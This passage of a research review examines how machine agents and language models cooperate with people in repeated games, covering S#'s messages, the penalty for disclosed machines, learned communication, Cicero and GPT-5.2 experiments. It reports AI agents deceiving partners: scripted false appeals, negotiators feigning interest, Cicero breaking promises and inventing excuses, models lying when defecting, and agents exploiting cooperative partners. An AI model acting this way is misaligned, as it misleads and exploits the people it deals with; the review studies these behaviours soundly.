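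People cooperated more with the complete version than with any of the others (*p* < 0.001 for each), and it earned more (*p* ≤ 0.001) and got better character ratings (*p* < 0.001). They also reported understanding its intentions better. According to the article's main text, this version did best on all four measures, but the supplement reports a significant difference in attraction only between the complete version and the insulting one. So the evidence that explanation makes people want to play again is weaker than the evidence that it makes them cooperate.

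Among the three limited versions, the insulting one scored worse on character than the silent one (*p* < 0.001). Together with the first study, this suggests that a rude message is worth sending only when it contains a plan.

Explanation is the best supported of the three properties, although the limited versions lacked warnings before punishment as well as proposals. The limited courteous version would punish someone without notice and then apologise, which may have confused people more than sending no messages at all.

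The studies support courtesy less strongly, since the factual style did just as well in the first one. They barely test learning speed. Oudah and colleagues chose S++ and EEE because the two behave and perform differently, but both settle on a coherent strategy within a fairly small number of rounds, so neither study included a slow learner. The main difference they observed between the two algorithms was in retaliation, so it would be more accurate to describe the winning combination as a firm learner that states its plans and avoids insults.

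The evidence that the combination is "sufficient" is also limited. The scores compare each machine with the average of the others in the same game, so a machine could come first and still cooperate poorly with people. Neither study included pairs of people for comparison, and four games at two universities cannot show that the combination would succeed elsewhere.

### What happened when people knew

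The participants in these studies did not know that every partner was a program, and telling them could have changed the results. Oudah and colleagues recruited them in groups so that they might think they were playing with each other, forbade questions about identity, and made the program pause before responding, as a person would.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of telling people they face a machine. They paired each of 698 people recruited online with another person or with S++ for at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and misled roughly half of them about whether their partner was a person or a machine.

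| Actual partner | Participants told "human" | Participants told "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 170 | 180 |
| S++ | 160 | 188 |

This design separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of participants' beliefs about the partner. Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with S++ and 41 per cent with people. Cooperation between people declined during the game, while S++ kept it roughly constant. But participants who thought they faced a machine, whether or not they were right, cooperated less by about ten percentage points, or five rounds in a game of 50.

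The drop cancelled the advantage of S++. It got more cooperation than a human partner did when people took it for a human, but less when they knew it was a machine. It caught up only late in the game, and it did so because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

In the first round, the difference in cooperation between the two labels was too small to distinguish from chance. In the second, the odds of a participant cooperating were about 1.6 times as high when the partner was labelled human, after allowing for what the partner had done in round one. People therefore responded differently to the same behaviour depending on the label.

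S++ may then have made matters worse by adjusting to people's prejudice and so confirming it. Its aspiration level started at 3 and fell further when people knew that it was a machine, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. This adjustment cannot be the whole explanation, because the label also reduced cooperation when the supposed machine was a person.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried a remedy with another 190 people. Before the game, they told them that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved essentially like those who had not received this advice.

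In this experiment, S++ sent no messages, so participants could judge it only by its label and its moves. Crandall and colleagues let S# talk but did not tell people it was a machine. Together, the two studies do not show how well S# would do if it both talked and disclosed that it was a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also collected their data in late 2017 and early 2018, before talking with a machine had become an everyday experience.

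### Why people cooperate less with machines

Psychologists call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty. Distrust does not explain the findings of Karpus and colleagues (2021). In their single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, people expected a machine to cooperate as often as a human would, yet 49 per cent cooperated with a human and only 36 per cent with a machine. In a trust game, where the first player takes a risk and the second decides whether to reward it, 75 per cent of people rewarded a human first player and 34 per cent rewarded a machine. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so fear of exploitation cannot explain the gap. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary of this work, people also felt less guilt about exploiting the machine.

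People may see no reason to care about a machine's points. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis surveyed the instructions in 160 experiments and found that 82 per cent did not explain what would happen to the machine's earnings. Participants may therefore suppose that defecting against a program, unlike defecting against a person, leaves nobody with less money. If so, part of the penalty comes from how researchers set up their experiments. It might shrink for an agent that bargains on behalf of a patient or a small business, provided the agent says whom it represents.

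Another possibility, from work that Anwar and Georgalos review, is that people put themselves in the place of a human partner but apply fixed rules to a program. Advice to treat the program like a human would then be hard to follow, because people would have to imagine feelings and intentions that they do not believe it has.

Giving a machine human features has not solved the problem. Simple cues such as eyes or recorded sighs generally make no difference to cooperation. In a study of 80 robot faces, people cooperated least with those that looked about two thirds of the way from mechanical to human.

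Recent results disagree on whether people cooperate less when they know they face an AI. Anwar and Georgalos cite three papers from 2025, by Dvorak and colleagues, Engel and colleagues, and von Schenk and colleagues, in which they did. In their own 2026 experiment, Anwar and Georgalos found no such drop once people could chat with a language model. They also cite the success of S#, but its partners did not know what it was, so their behaviour reveals little about whether people cooperate less with a known machine.

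### Can better results justify concealment?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that people might reasonably agree to let machines pass as human if they know that disclosure makes cooperation worse and value cooperation enough to accept being deceived. The researchers compare this with orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where the jury agrees not to know who is playing and chooses better musicians as a result.

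They also identify two weaknesses in the comparison. The screen protects musicians from discrimination, whereas nobody owes fairness to a machine. Consent is harder to obtain, because a machine that asks for permission to hide its nature has already revealed it. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy, and someone who disagreed could not opt out of a particular conversation.

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt takes a stricter view in comments on the experiment published by Nature Middle East (2019). He favours a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He adds that contact with another person has benefits that are hard to measure and easily lost in the pursuit of efficiency.

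Whether concealment improves results depends on whose results count. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants who cooperated more with S++ also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), which supports the idea that both sides gain. But in Chicken, the same learner will keep insisting on its preferred outcome if its partner keeps yielding, so concealment there could make people easier to exploit. In the first study of tone, too, S# earned more than EEE#, while its human partners earned less than EEE#'s did. A company could therefore truthfully report that concealment improved its agent's performance even if the improvement came from its customers' losses.

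The deception may also be unnecessary. If conversation removes the penalty, as Anwar and Georgalos's result suggests, a designer can get the cooperation without it. A ten-point gain in a silent game is weak support for deceiving people when the machine could introduce itself and explain its plan.

For commercial products in the European Union, Article 50 of the Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) generally requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the date the duty takes effect. S# could hardly rely on the exception for obvious cases, since participants judged it to be human about as often as they judged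 real people to be.

### When influence becomes manipulation

A machine can tell people that it is a machine and still mislead them in other ways. S#'s proposals and threats influence people through accurate, if sometimes unwelcome, information. They describe what S# is about to do, so a person who believes them understands the choice better. Some of the messages that Oudah and colleagues wrote are not accurate. In the second study, the insulting version could ask for help by saying, "I need money to support my family." The program had no family, and the request could work only on someone who believed that it did.

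The courteous messages raise a subtler problem because they suggest regret when the machine apologises for punishing its partner, and a good opinion when it calls the partner honest. S# sends these messages when certain events occur in the game, whatever the partner's character. Most people would accept such politeness from a shop assistant, but it is more troubling when a designer chooses compliments because tests show that they make people give up more. The factual style got similar results without apologies or compliments, so a designer would lose little by leaving them out.

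European law sets a much higher threshold for prohibiting manipulation. Article 5 of the same Act prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A false story that makes someone lose a few points in a game would not meet that threshold. A similar story sent to millions of customers might cost each of them too little to count as significant harm, yet still transfer a great deal of money in total.

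S# chooses from a short list of sentences that anyone can check for false claims before the machine uses them. A system that writes a new appeal for each person has no such list, so its designer has to test what it tells people in practice.

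## Messages learned by training instead of written in advance

The designers of S# wrote its 19 speech acts and decided which event should produce each one. With reinforcement learning, agents can instead learn both what messages mean and when to send them. The designer gives two agents a channel for symbols that have no fixed meaning and rewards them only for the points they earn in the game. If the symbols prove useful, the agents will have developed their own language.

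Most research on learned messages uses games in which the agents want the same thing. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one study of agents that competed without any common goal. Early results were discouraging in games with mixed motives, which lie between these extremes.

### Two policies and one reward

Each agent learns a policy for speaking, which turns its information into a message, and a policy for acting, which turns its information and the messages it receives into a move. After a game with a high reward, training makes the agent more likely to repeat the messages and moves it used. The reward does not depend on whether a message was true or clear.

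At the start of training, the messages are noise. A listener who reacts to noise does worse than one who ignores it, so even agents with identical interests can get stuck in a babbling equilibrium. When interests conflict, the speaker can also learn to mislead a listener who starts to respond, and the listener then learns from its losses to stop responding.

S# avoids the first problem because its partners know what "I'll cooperate" means before the game begins.

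### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of neural networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private values for the items. The agents alternated for four to ten turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

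When selfish agents could see each other's proposals, they learned to compromise. In one game, two agents divided five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued these at 8, 7 and 1 points each, and the second at 8, 3 and 2. The second agent asked for four peppers and two cherries, then gave up one of the cherries, which lowered its own score by 3 points and raised its partner's by 7. The final offer was worth 37 points to the first agent and 35 to the second, a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

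These proposals were binding, so they were not cheap talk. To test cheap talk, Cao and colleagues hid the proposals and let the agents exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, so an agent had to accept a division without seeing it. The researchers also trained "prosocial" agents, whose reward was the sum of both players' points.

| What the agents could exchange | Selfish pairs: share of the best joint result | Prosocial pairs: share of the best joint result |
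|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and visible proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols and mostly repeated a single one while secretly proposing to take everything. Prosocial agents used the symbols to share information. A separate program could work out the second agent's private values from the prosocial agents' messages with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for selfish agents and 20 per cent by chance.

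Making agents prosocial is not a full solution for a machine that deals with people, because the designer controls only the machine's reward. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent with a community of ten, only one of which was prosocial. When the selfish agent moved first and could see proposals, it took 81 per cent of its maximum possible reward from the prosocial agent. When each partner also had a name tag, the selfish agent learned which one to exploit and took 96 per cent.

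Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish lies. They described the signalling in S# as "heavily engineered" and asked whether a learning algorithm could discover something similar by itself.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix et al., 2021) showed that partly competing agents can learn to communicate, although they communicate less as their conflict grows. The agents played a version of Crawford and Sobel's game in which the listener chooses a point on a circle, and the speaker and listener have different targets. Suppose each player's loss is the number of degrees between the chosen point and their own target. If the listener has no information, each player's average loss is 90. If the speaker reveals everything, the listener loses nothing and the speaker's loss is the distance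 between the two targets. Both players therefore do better with full honesty than with silence if the targets are less than 90 degrees apart.

Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication of this kind from manipulation, in which the speaker gains at the listener's expense. They could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' cheap-talk result, and concluded that communication emerges in the negotiation game only if both agents benefit from it. Selfish agents did learn to communicate after a small change to the game made communication benefit both of them.

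### Checking whether the listener listens

A message can accurately predict what the speaker will do and still have no effect on the listener. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call it positive signalling when a message predicts the speaker's action, and positive listening when it affects the listener. They trained agents on games with a table of payoffs, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents could send a message before each move that didn't itself change the payoffs. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, as they do in the S# studies, the agents never learned to communicate.

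When the payoffs changed at random each round, the agents' messages began to match their next actions. To test whether this was communication, Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one before it reached the listener. In games with two actions per player, the score for how well messages matched actions hardly changed: it was 0.202 without the replacement and 0.198 with it. The same layers of the neural network produced both the action and the message, so the two were related even when the message was useless. With separate networks, the score fell to 0.028.

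A better test is to keep the situation fixed, change only the message, and compare the listener's choices. If a listener cooperates 90 per cent of the time after one symbol and 30 per cent after another, the message affects its choices. A rate of 60 per cent after both would show no effect. Lowe and colleagues ran a version of this test and found practically no effect in 89 per cent of the games with two actions per player. They warn against simply switching the channel off after training, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar blank input even if the messages never contained anything useful.

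Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues, in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent the problem by biasing agents to send informative messages and to respond to the messages they receive. These agents performed better, but a built-in tendency to listen is risky if the partner gains from lying.

### Theory of learned cheap talk

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) proved what one kind of learner will do in Crawford and Sobel's original game, in which the speaker wants the listener to choose a number that exceeds the true one by a fixed bias. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) had simulated the same game under different assumptions.

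| | Calvano and colleagues | Condorelli and Furlan |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Q-learner | Simple reinforcement learner |
| Listener | Always knows the speaker's current policy and gives the best reply | Learns in the same way as the speaker |
| Random exploration | Falls to a low level but never stops | Fades towards zero |
| Possible numbers | 21 in the simulations | 6 in the main simulations |
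| Memory of earlier rounds | None | None |
| Evidence | Proofs and simulations | Simulations |

Calvano and colleagues show that babbling cannot last when the speaker and listener want the same thing. Suppose the speaker happens to send one symbol slightly more often when the number is high. The listener then responds to that symbol with a slightly higher choice. This increases the reward when the number is high, so the speaker sends the symbol more often in that case, and the difference grows.

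If learning settles down, the resulting language is guaranteed to achieve at least 98 per cent of the gain from perfect information when there are 21 possible numbers. In the worst case, the speaker has a separate message for the middle number and divides the ten numbers on each side, moving outwards, into groups of one, two, three and four, with one message for each group. If neighbouring numbers are 1 apart, the listener's squared errors over the 21 numbers add up to 15 with this language, about 2 per cent of the total of 770 with no information. The guarantee approaches 100 per cent as the number of possible values increases.

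Exploration can keep the language from becoming perfect. Suppose an otherwise honest speaker picks a random message 10 per cent of the time. A listener who hears "0.05" allows for this and chooses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. The message "0" leads the listener to choose exactly 0.05, so a speaker whose number is 0.05 does better by sending "0" instead, even though both want the listener to get the number right. As more numbers share the message "0", it becomes less precise. In the simulations, learners that started out perfectly honest ended up with 98.5 to 99.7 per cent of the possible gain.

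When interests differ, Calvano and colleagues prove that learning never settles into any of the game's equilibria once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring numbers. With 21 numbers, this threshold is 0.025. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the speaker used one message for a group of high numbers. Below that group, it kept switching to the messages used for slightly higher numbers, so the messages' meanings kept changing. Both players still earned more on average than in the best equilibrium, because the listener always interpreted the messages correctly as their meanings changed. The higher payoffs were observed only in the simulations and have not been proved.

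Condorelli and Furlan's learners did settle, usually very close to an equilibrium. Messages became less informative as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best one, and above 0.3 babbling was the only equilibrium. With six numbers, Calvano and colleagues' threshold would be 0.1, so the two papers' results appear to conflict above that point. This is probably because Condorelli and Furlan's learners gradually stop exploring and their listener adapts slowly instead of immediately.

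Neither model describes a person in a 50-round game. Condorelli and Furlan's learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, and few people could follow a language whose meanings keep shifting. Calvano and colleagues expect messages to be less informative if the listener falls behind, and they are considering experiments with people. When some listeners in further simulations took messages literally, the speaker adopted the obvious vocabulary, such as "0.3" for 0.3. A human partner who already speaks English might therefore keep the language stable.

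### Bargaining in English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues (2017) started with human language instead of arbitrary symbols. They collected thousands of conversations in which people divided books, hats and balls, and trained a neural network to imitate these conversations. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the deals it reached with a copy of itself.

If both copies kept learning, their messages drifted away from English. The reward depended only on the final deal, so a garbled sentence that the other copy understood worked as well as a grammatical one. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one copy fixed and regularly trained the other to imitate people again.

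The trained agents bargained harder than the agent that only imitated people, and some people who negotiated with them left without a deal. The agents also learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it, though nobody had programmed them to do this. Keeping an agent's English close to human English makes its messages readable but doesn't prevent them from being deceptive.

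### Cicero: planning first, then talking

Cicero, built by Meta's Diplomacy team, keeps the choice of moves separate from the wording of messages. The team described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at once. Players need allies to make progress, but no promise is binding.

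Cicero plans its moves with a method that rewards good results and penalises departures from how people usually play. The probability of a move is proportional to

*h* × exp(*v*/λ),

where *h* is the probability that a human player would choose it, *v* is its estimated value, and λ determines how closely Cicero follows human habits. Suppose people attack 20 per cent of the time and hold their position 80 per cent of the time, but attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, the method attacks about 40 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.05, it attacks about 65 per cent of the time.

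Reinforcement learning among copies of the same agent can produce strategies that work only if everyone else plays the same unusual way. Staying close to human play gives Cicero the kind of assumption about its partners that Loftin and Oliehoek showed a learner must have.

Before writing to another player, Cicero predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far. It then chooses its own move and one to suggest to the recipient, and a language model writes a message that fits both. Other programs remove messages that are nonsensical or likely to weaken Cicero's position. The language model learned to write by imitating people, so reinforcement learning shaped Cicero's plans but not its wording. S# also chooses a plan before describing it, but can only use ready-made sentences.

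Cicero played 40 online games against people who did not know during the games that one of the players was a program. Its average score was more than double that of the other players, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. These scores depend on both tactics and messages, so they don't show how much the messages contributed.

Cicero's makers described it as largely honest, since its messages reflected the moves it planned at the time. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *AI Deception*. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England, then promised England its support. In another, it explained a silence by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero could also send an honest message, change its plan and attack the recipient. S# has the same limitation, since it can change plans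 after making an honest proposal.

Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, mainly through tactics, but was limited in its ability to persuade or deceive. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' examples, since an agent can break promises without being a skilled liar. Cicero's victories are therefore weak evidence that its messages made people more cooperative.

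### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models can already interpret "I'll cooperate if you do", so reinforcement learning can start from a shared vocabulary. But in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that models initially inclined to cooperate became greedy when trained only to maximise their own reward, and could exploit even advanced commercial models.

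Piche and colleagues got better results with a method called Advantage Alignment. The method encourages moves that also help the partner if play has so far gone better than expected for the model, and moves that hurt the partner if it has gone worse. This resembles tit-for-tat, but the model learns it through training. Models trained this way achieved higher joint payoffs and resisted exploitation by greedy agents. One of the test games, Trust-and-Split, requires players to communicate in ordinary language to do well together.

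Changing the reward is another option. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on moral principles, such as a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The model could unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. But it chose actions without sending messages, so the study offers little evidence about honesty in conversation.

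A trained model can also influence how its partner learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained models to steer other learning models. The trained models led their partners into exploitable outcomes in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but towards cooperation in the stag hunt. The designer's choice of reward and game therefore largely determined whether the partner benefited.

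All three studies used software partners and did not test the trained models with people. A person may respond to retaliation differently than a program does, and may stop playing after a few unpleasant rounds. In 2017, hard bargaining by Lewis and colleagues' agents had already led some people to walk away without a deal.

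## Language models as conversation partners in repeated games

People can also play with a commercial language model that nobody has trained for the game. Such a model needs neither S#'s list of speech acts nor a language learned from scratch. But its parameters stay fixed during play, so it doesn't learn from reward and can adapt only to what is in its prompt, such as the conversation so far and the players' earlier moves. If people cooperate with it anyway, the messages may matter more than S#'s method for choosing among experts.

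### Four conditions with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos ran the most direct test. In the October 2026 version of their experiment, 234 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, 30 rounds in all. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player 0. These payoffs and the 80 per cent chance of another round were the same as in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment.

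These settings favour cooperation, which permanent punishment can sustain at any weight above (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35. At a weight of 0.8, cooperating is worthwhile for a player who is only 27 per cent confident that the partner uses permanent punishment rather than always defecting.

Participants who played with GPT-5.2 knew that it was an AI. In the chat conditions, they could write freely for three minutes before a game or two minutes before every round. The model chose its action using the conversation and the history of the current game. The researchers reset it before each new game and did not tell it how many games there would be, so it treated every game as a first meeting. Their paper does not print the full prompt, so it is unclear whether the model's habits in conversation came from its training or from the prompt.

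| Partner | Chat | People's cooperation, all rounds | First rounds only | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before the first round | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% | 83% | 80% |

One conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and talking again before every later round added less than one point more. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that later conversations had little lost cooperation to restore, because GPT-5.2 opened nearly every game by cooperating and rarely defected first.

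The people who chatted with GPT-5.2 and those who played with it in silence came from different laboratories. This is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between them, but it makes the gap's exact size less certain. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and human partners has the same flaw and a much smaller gap.

### Human partners and GPT-5.2

When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with each other across all seven games (*p* = 0.051) and 3 points more in the last three (*p* = 0.562). These *p* values imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 0 to 17 points for all seven games and −7 to 13 points for the last three. In the last three games, people could therefore have cooperated modestly more with GPT-5.2 or modestly more with each other.

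In a March 2026 draft, Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people trust the AI less than they trust each other. They had no human pairs of their own yet, so they used Dvorak and Fehrler's data for comparison. Cooperation between those human pairs rose to between 94 and 99 per cent in the last three games, while cooperation with GPT-5.2 in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment stayed at about 82 per cent. Their new human pairs reached only 80 per cent, so the gap that had suggested distrust disappeared. In the October version, they also acknowledge that players in the older experiment saw noisy signals of each other's actions, which makes the two experiments' cooperation rates hard to compare.

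Anwar and Georgalos now write that communication makes the machine penalty disappear. They found no penalty when people could chat, but they didn't test pairs of people playing without chat, so the experiment can't show that chat removed a penalty.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found in a large online experiment that people playing two-player games were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decision, even though their choices still affected another person. Telling people that a machine represents someone may therefore not be enough to make them treat it as they would treat that person.

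Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov reached a more favourable conclusion in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*. In one of their experiments, 100 people played a thirty-round game. Anwar and Georgalos cite the paper as evidence that communication also increases cooperation with language models in single-round games. This suggests that people respond to conversation even when there is no later round in which to punish a broken promise.

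### Inferring strategies from choices

Two people who cooperate equally often may be following different strategies. One might cooperate whatever happens, while the other would stop as soon as the partner defected. Researchers can see only the choices people make, so they have to estimate how common each strategy is.

Anwar and Georgalos's March draft describes the method. It starts with a list of candidates, including always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat and permanent punishment. The method assumes that a person follows one of these but makes a mistake in each round with probability *e*. If *m* of a person's *n* choices differ from what a strategy prescribes, the probability of that record is

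*e*^*m* × (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *m*).

A program then searches for the error rate and the share of people using each strategy that together make everyone's records most probable.

Suppose a partner defects only in round 2 of a five-round game, and a person responds by defecting only in round 3. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the calculation looks like this:

| Strategy | Prescribed choices (C = cooperate, D = defect) | Mismatches | Probability of the record |
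|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | 0 | 0.774 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 1 | 0.041 |
| Punish for two rounds | C C D D C | 1 | 0.041 |
| Permanent punishment | C C D D D | 2 | 0.002 |

If these four strategies were equally common, this person would be about 90 per cent likely to be using tit-for-tat. But if the partner had never defected and the person had cooperated throughout, all four strategies would have prescribed the same five choices. The record would then have a probability of 0.774 under each strategy, so it would be no evidence of which one the person was using.

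High cooperation therefore makes strategies difficult to identify, as Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge. In their October version, the most common strategy was always cooperating when the partner was GPT-5.2, and tit-for-tat when the partner was human. People may have been more forgiving towards the model, or GPT-5.2 may rarely have given them anything to retaliate against.

The March estimates show how unstable the results can be. Among people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, the estimated share who always cooperated was 40 per cent over all seven games but 12 per cent over the last three, though their cooperation rate hardly changed. In games with a single chat, GPT-5.2's own estimated use of permanent punishment fell from 43 to 10 per cent. The researchers reset the model before each game, so it can't have learned from earlier ones. The draft attributes the shift to changes in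 people's play, but with so few defections to learn from, the estimates could also move a lot by chance. A partner programmed to defect at set moments would give clearer evidence.

### Who promised and who threatened

GPT-5.2 and the people it played with talked very differently. The table shows per-round counts of what each speaker wrote in games with chat before every round.

| Content | GPT-5.2 | People talking to GPT-5.2 | People talking to people |
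|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or promise | 99% | 27% | 45% |
| Promise to cooperate if the partner does | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| Threat of punishment | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| Identifiable rule for later rounds | 80% | 3% | 3% |

In games with a single chat, GPT-5.2 threatened punishment in 96 per cent of conversations, and the strategy it announced most often was tit-for-tat. It thus produced proposals, conditions and warnings like those S#'s designers had written by hand. S# had also threatened its partners more often than people did. A language model can evidently produce such messages without a separate message system for each expert, although the unpublished prompt may have encouraged them.

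Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. Both results mostly reflect the behaviour of GPT-5.2. When participants could chat before every round, those who had promised conditional cooperation cooperated in 98 per cent of the 423 cases where the condition held. Those who had threatened punishment defected in 50 per cent of the 108 cases where their partner had defected in the previous round. People made only about 14 of the 558 threats in these games, so at least 94 of those 108 cases must have involved the model's threats.

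The figure for threats may understate GPT-5.2's reliability, because a threat made after one defection can refer to the next one. If the model sends a message that it will cooperate now and retaliate if the person defects again, cooperating matches the message, but this measure would count the threat as unfulfilled.

There is much less evidence about whether people kept their word to the machine. In games with chat before every round, they stated only 26 identifiable rules and followed 22 of them. When people played each other, cooperation followed 85 per cent of messages with a commitment and 78 per cent of those without one, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.27). Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people feel bound by promises even to a machine, but 26 rules are too few, and the two percentages too similar, to establish this.

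### Partners who cooperate first

A person can exploit a model that always cooperates in the first round. In this game, a person who defects in that round gets 37 points instead of 30. A model with no memory of the last game will cooperate again at the start of the next, so the same person can exploit it again.

Whether it pays to keep defecting depends on how reliably the model retaliates. At a weight of 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 150 points. Always defecting against tit-for-tat is worth 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points, where 4 is the combined weight of all later rounds. If the model lets each defection pass with probability *g*, always defecting is worth

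37 + 4 × (17 + 20*g*).

This exceeds 150 when *g* is above about 0.56. A patient partner could get 145 points by always defecting against a model that retaliated only half the time, so the model would narrowly deter them.

People who could not chat with GPT-5.2 defected in 42 per cent of first rounds, although the model nearly always cooperated. Anwar and Georgalos interpret this as people exploiting a benevolent machine. But some participants may have defected because they expected the model to defect, and the researchers did not ask about their expectations. With chat, first-round defection fell to about 10 per cent. Either explanation fits this drop, because the model's promises could have reassured distrustful participants and its threats could have deterred opportunistic ones.

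Excessive generosity can also discourage cooperation. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), people talked with models before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Models that acted fairly overcame the machine penalty, which is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people, but models that acted selfishly or altruistically did not.

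Some models are much easier to exploit than others. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when a partner defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for exploiting a cooperator, a partner who defected every fourth round without retaliation would average 3.5 points a round and leave the model with 2.25. Llama 3, by contrast, exploited its partners unless they always cooperated.

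Not all models do what they say they will. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which tested groups of models playing together, conversation visible to the whole group raised average cooperation from 59 to 92 per cent. Qwen, a family of Chinese models, reached only 62 per cent even with full communication and often lied when defecting. Private conversation alone reduced cooperation among Google's Gemini models from 55.5 to 31.5 per cent. GPT-5.2's good results with people are therefore weak evidence about how other models would behave.

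### When the partners prefer different outcomes

Language models have had more trouble with games like the concert game than with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models in ten-round games without chat. GPT-4, a predecessor of GPT-5.2, performed best overall.

GPT-4 was hard to exploit in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. Both players knew the game would last ten rounds, so constant defection was the equilibrium, but both players missed out on the gains from cooperation. When told that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again.

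In the researchers' version of the concert game, GPT-4 received 10 points and its partner 7 if both chose one option, and the reverse if both chose the other. A simple program alternated between the two options, which is a common human solution. GPT-4 always chose the option with the higher payoff for itself, so the players coordinated in only half the rounds.

| GPT-4's behaviour towards the alternating partner | GPT-4's average | Partner's average |
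|---|---|---|
| Always chooses its own favourite | 5 | 3.5 |
| Takes turns | 8.5 | 8.5 |

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next choice, its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards, but it did not use them when choosing its own action. They therefore had it state a prediction before every choice, and it then started taking turns from round 5.

Akata and colleagues had 195 people play both games with GPT-4 and told them only that their partner might be human or artificial. People also coordinated more often and earned more in the concert game when the model had to predict their choice first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not. Participants more often thought the predicting version was human. Since nobody could send messages, the experiment does not show whether one such as "Let's take turns" would have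 worked as well.

Later models vary in how well they coordinate in this kind of game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of models played repeated versions of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end, GPT-4o did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between companies and between generations of models. Its tests include two versions of the concert game that swap which option favours which player, so that a bias toward a particular label isn't mistaken for a strategy.

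Conversation does not reliably improve coordination. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages between models consistently improved coordination in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to worsen it in the concert game, possibly because each model argued for its own favourite, as people did when both could announce a plan. The models that requested identical shares of resources without asking about each other's needs had a related difficulty with private preferences. All of these conversations were between models, so a person who suggested taking turns might get a better result.

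### Does learning during the game matter?

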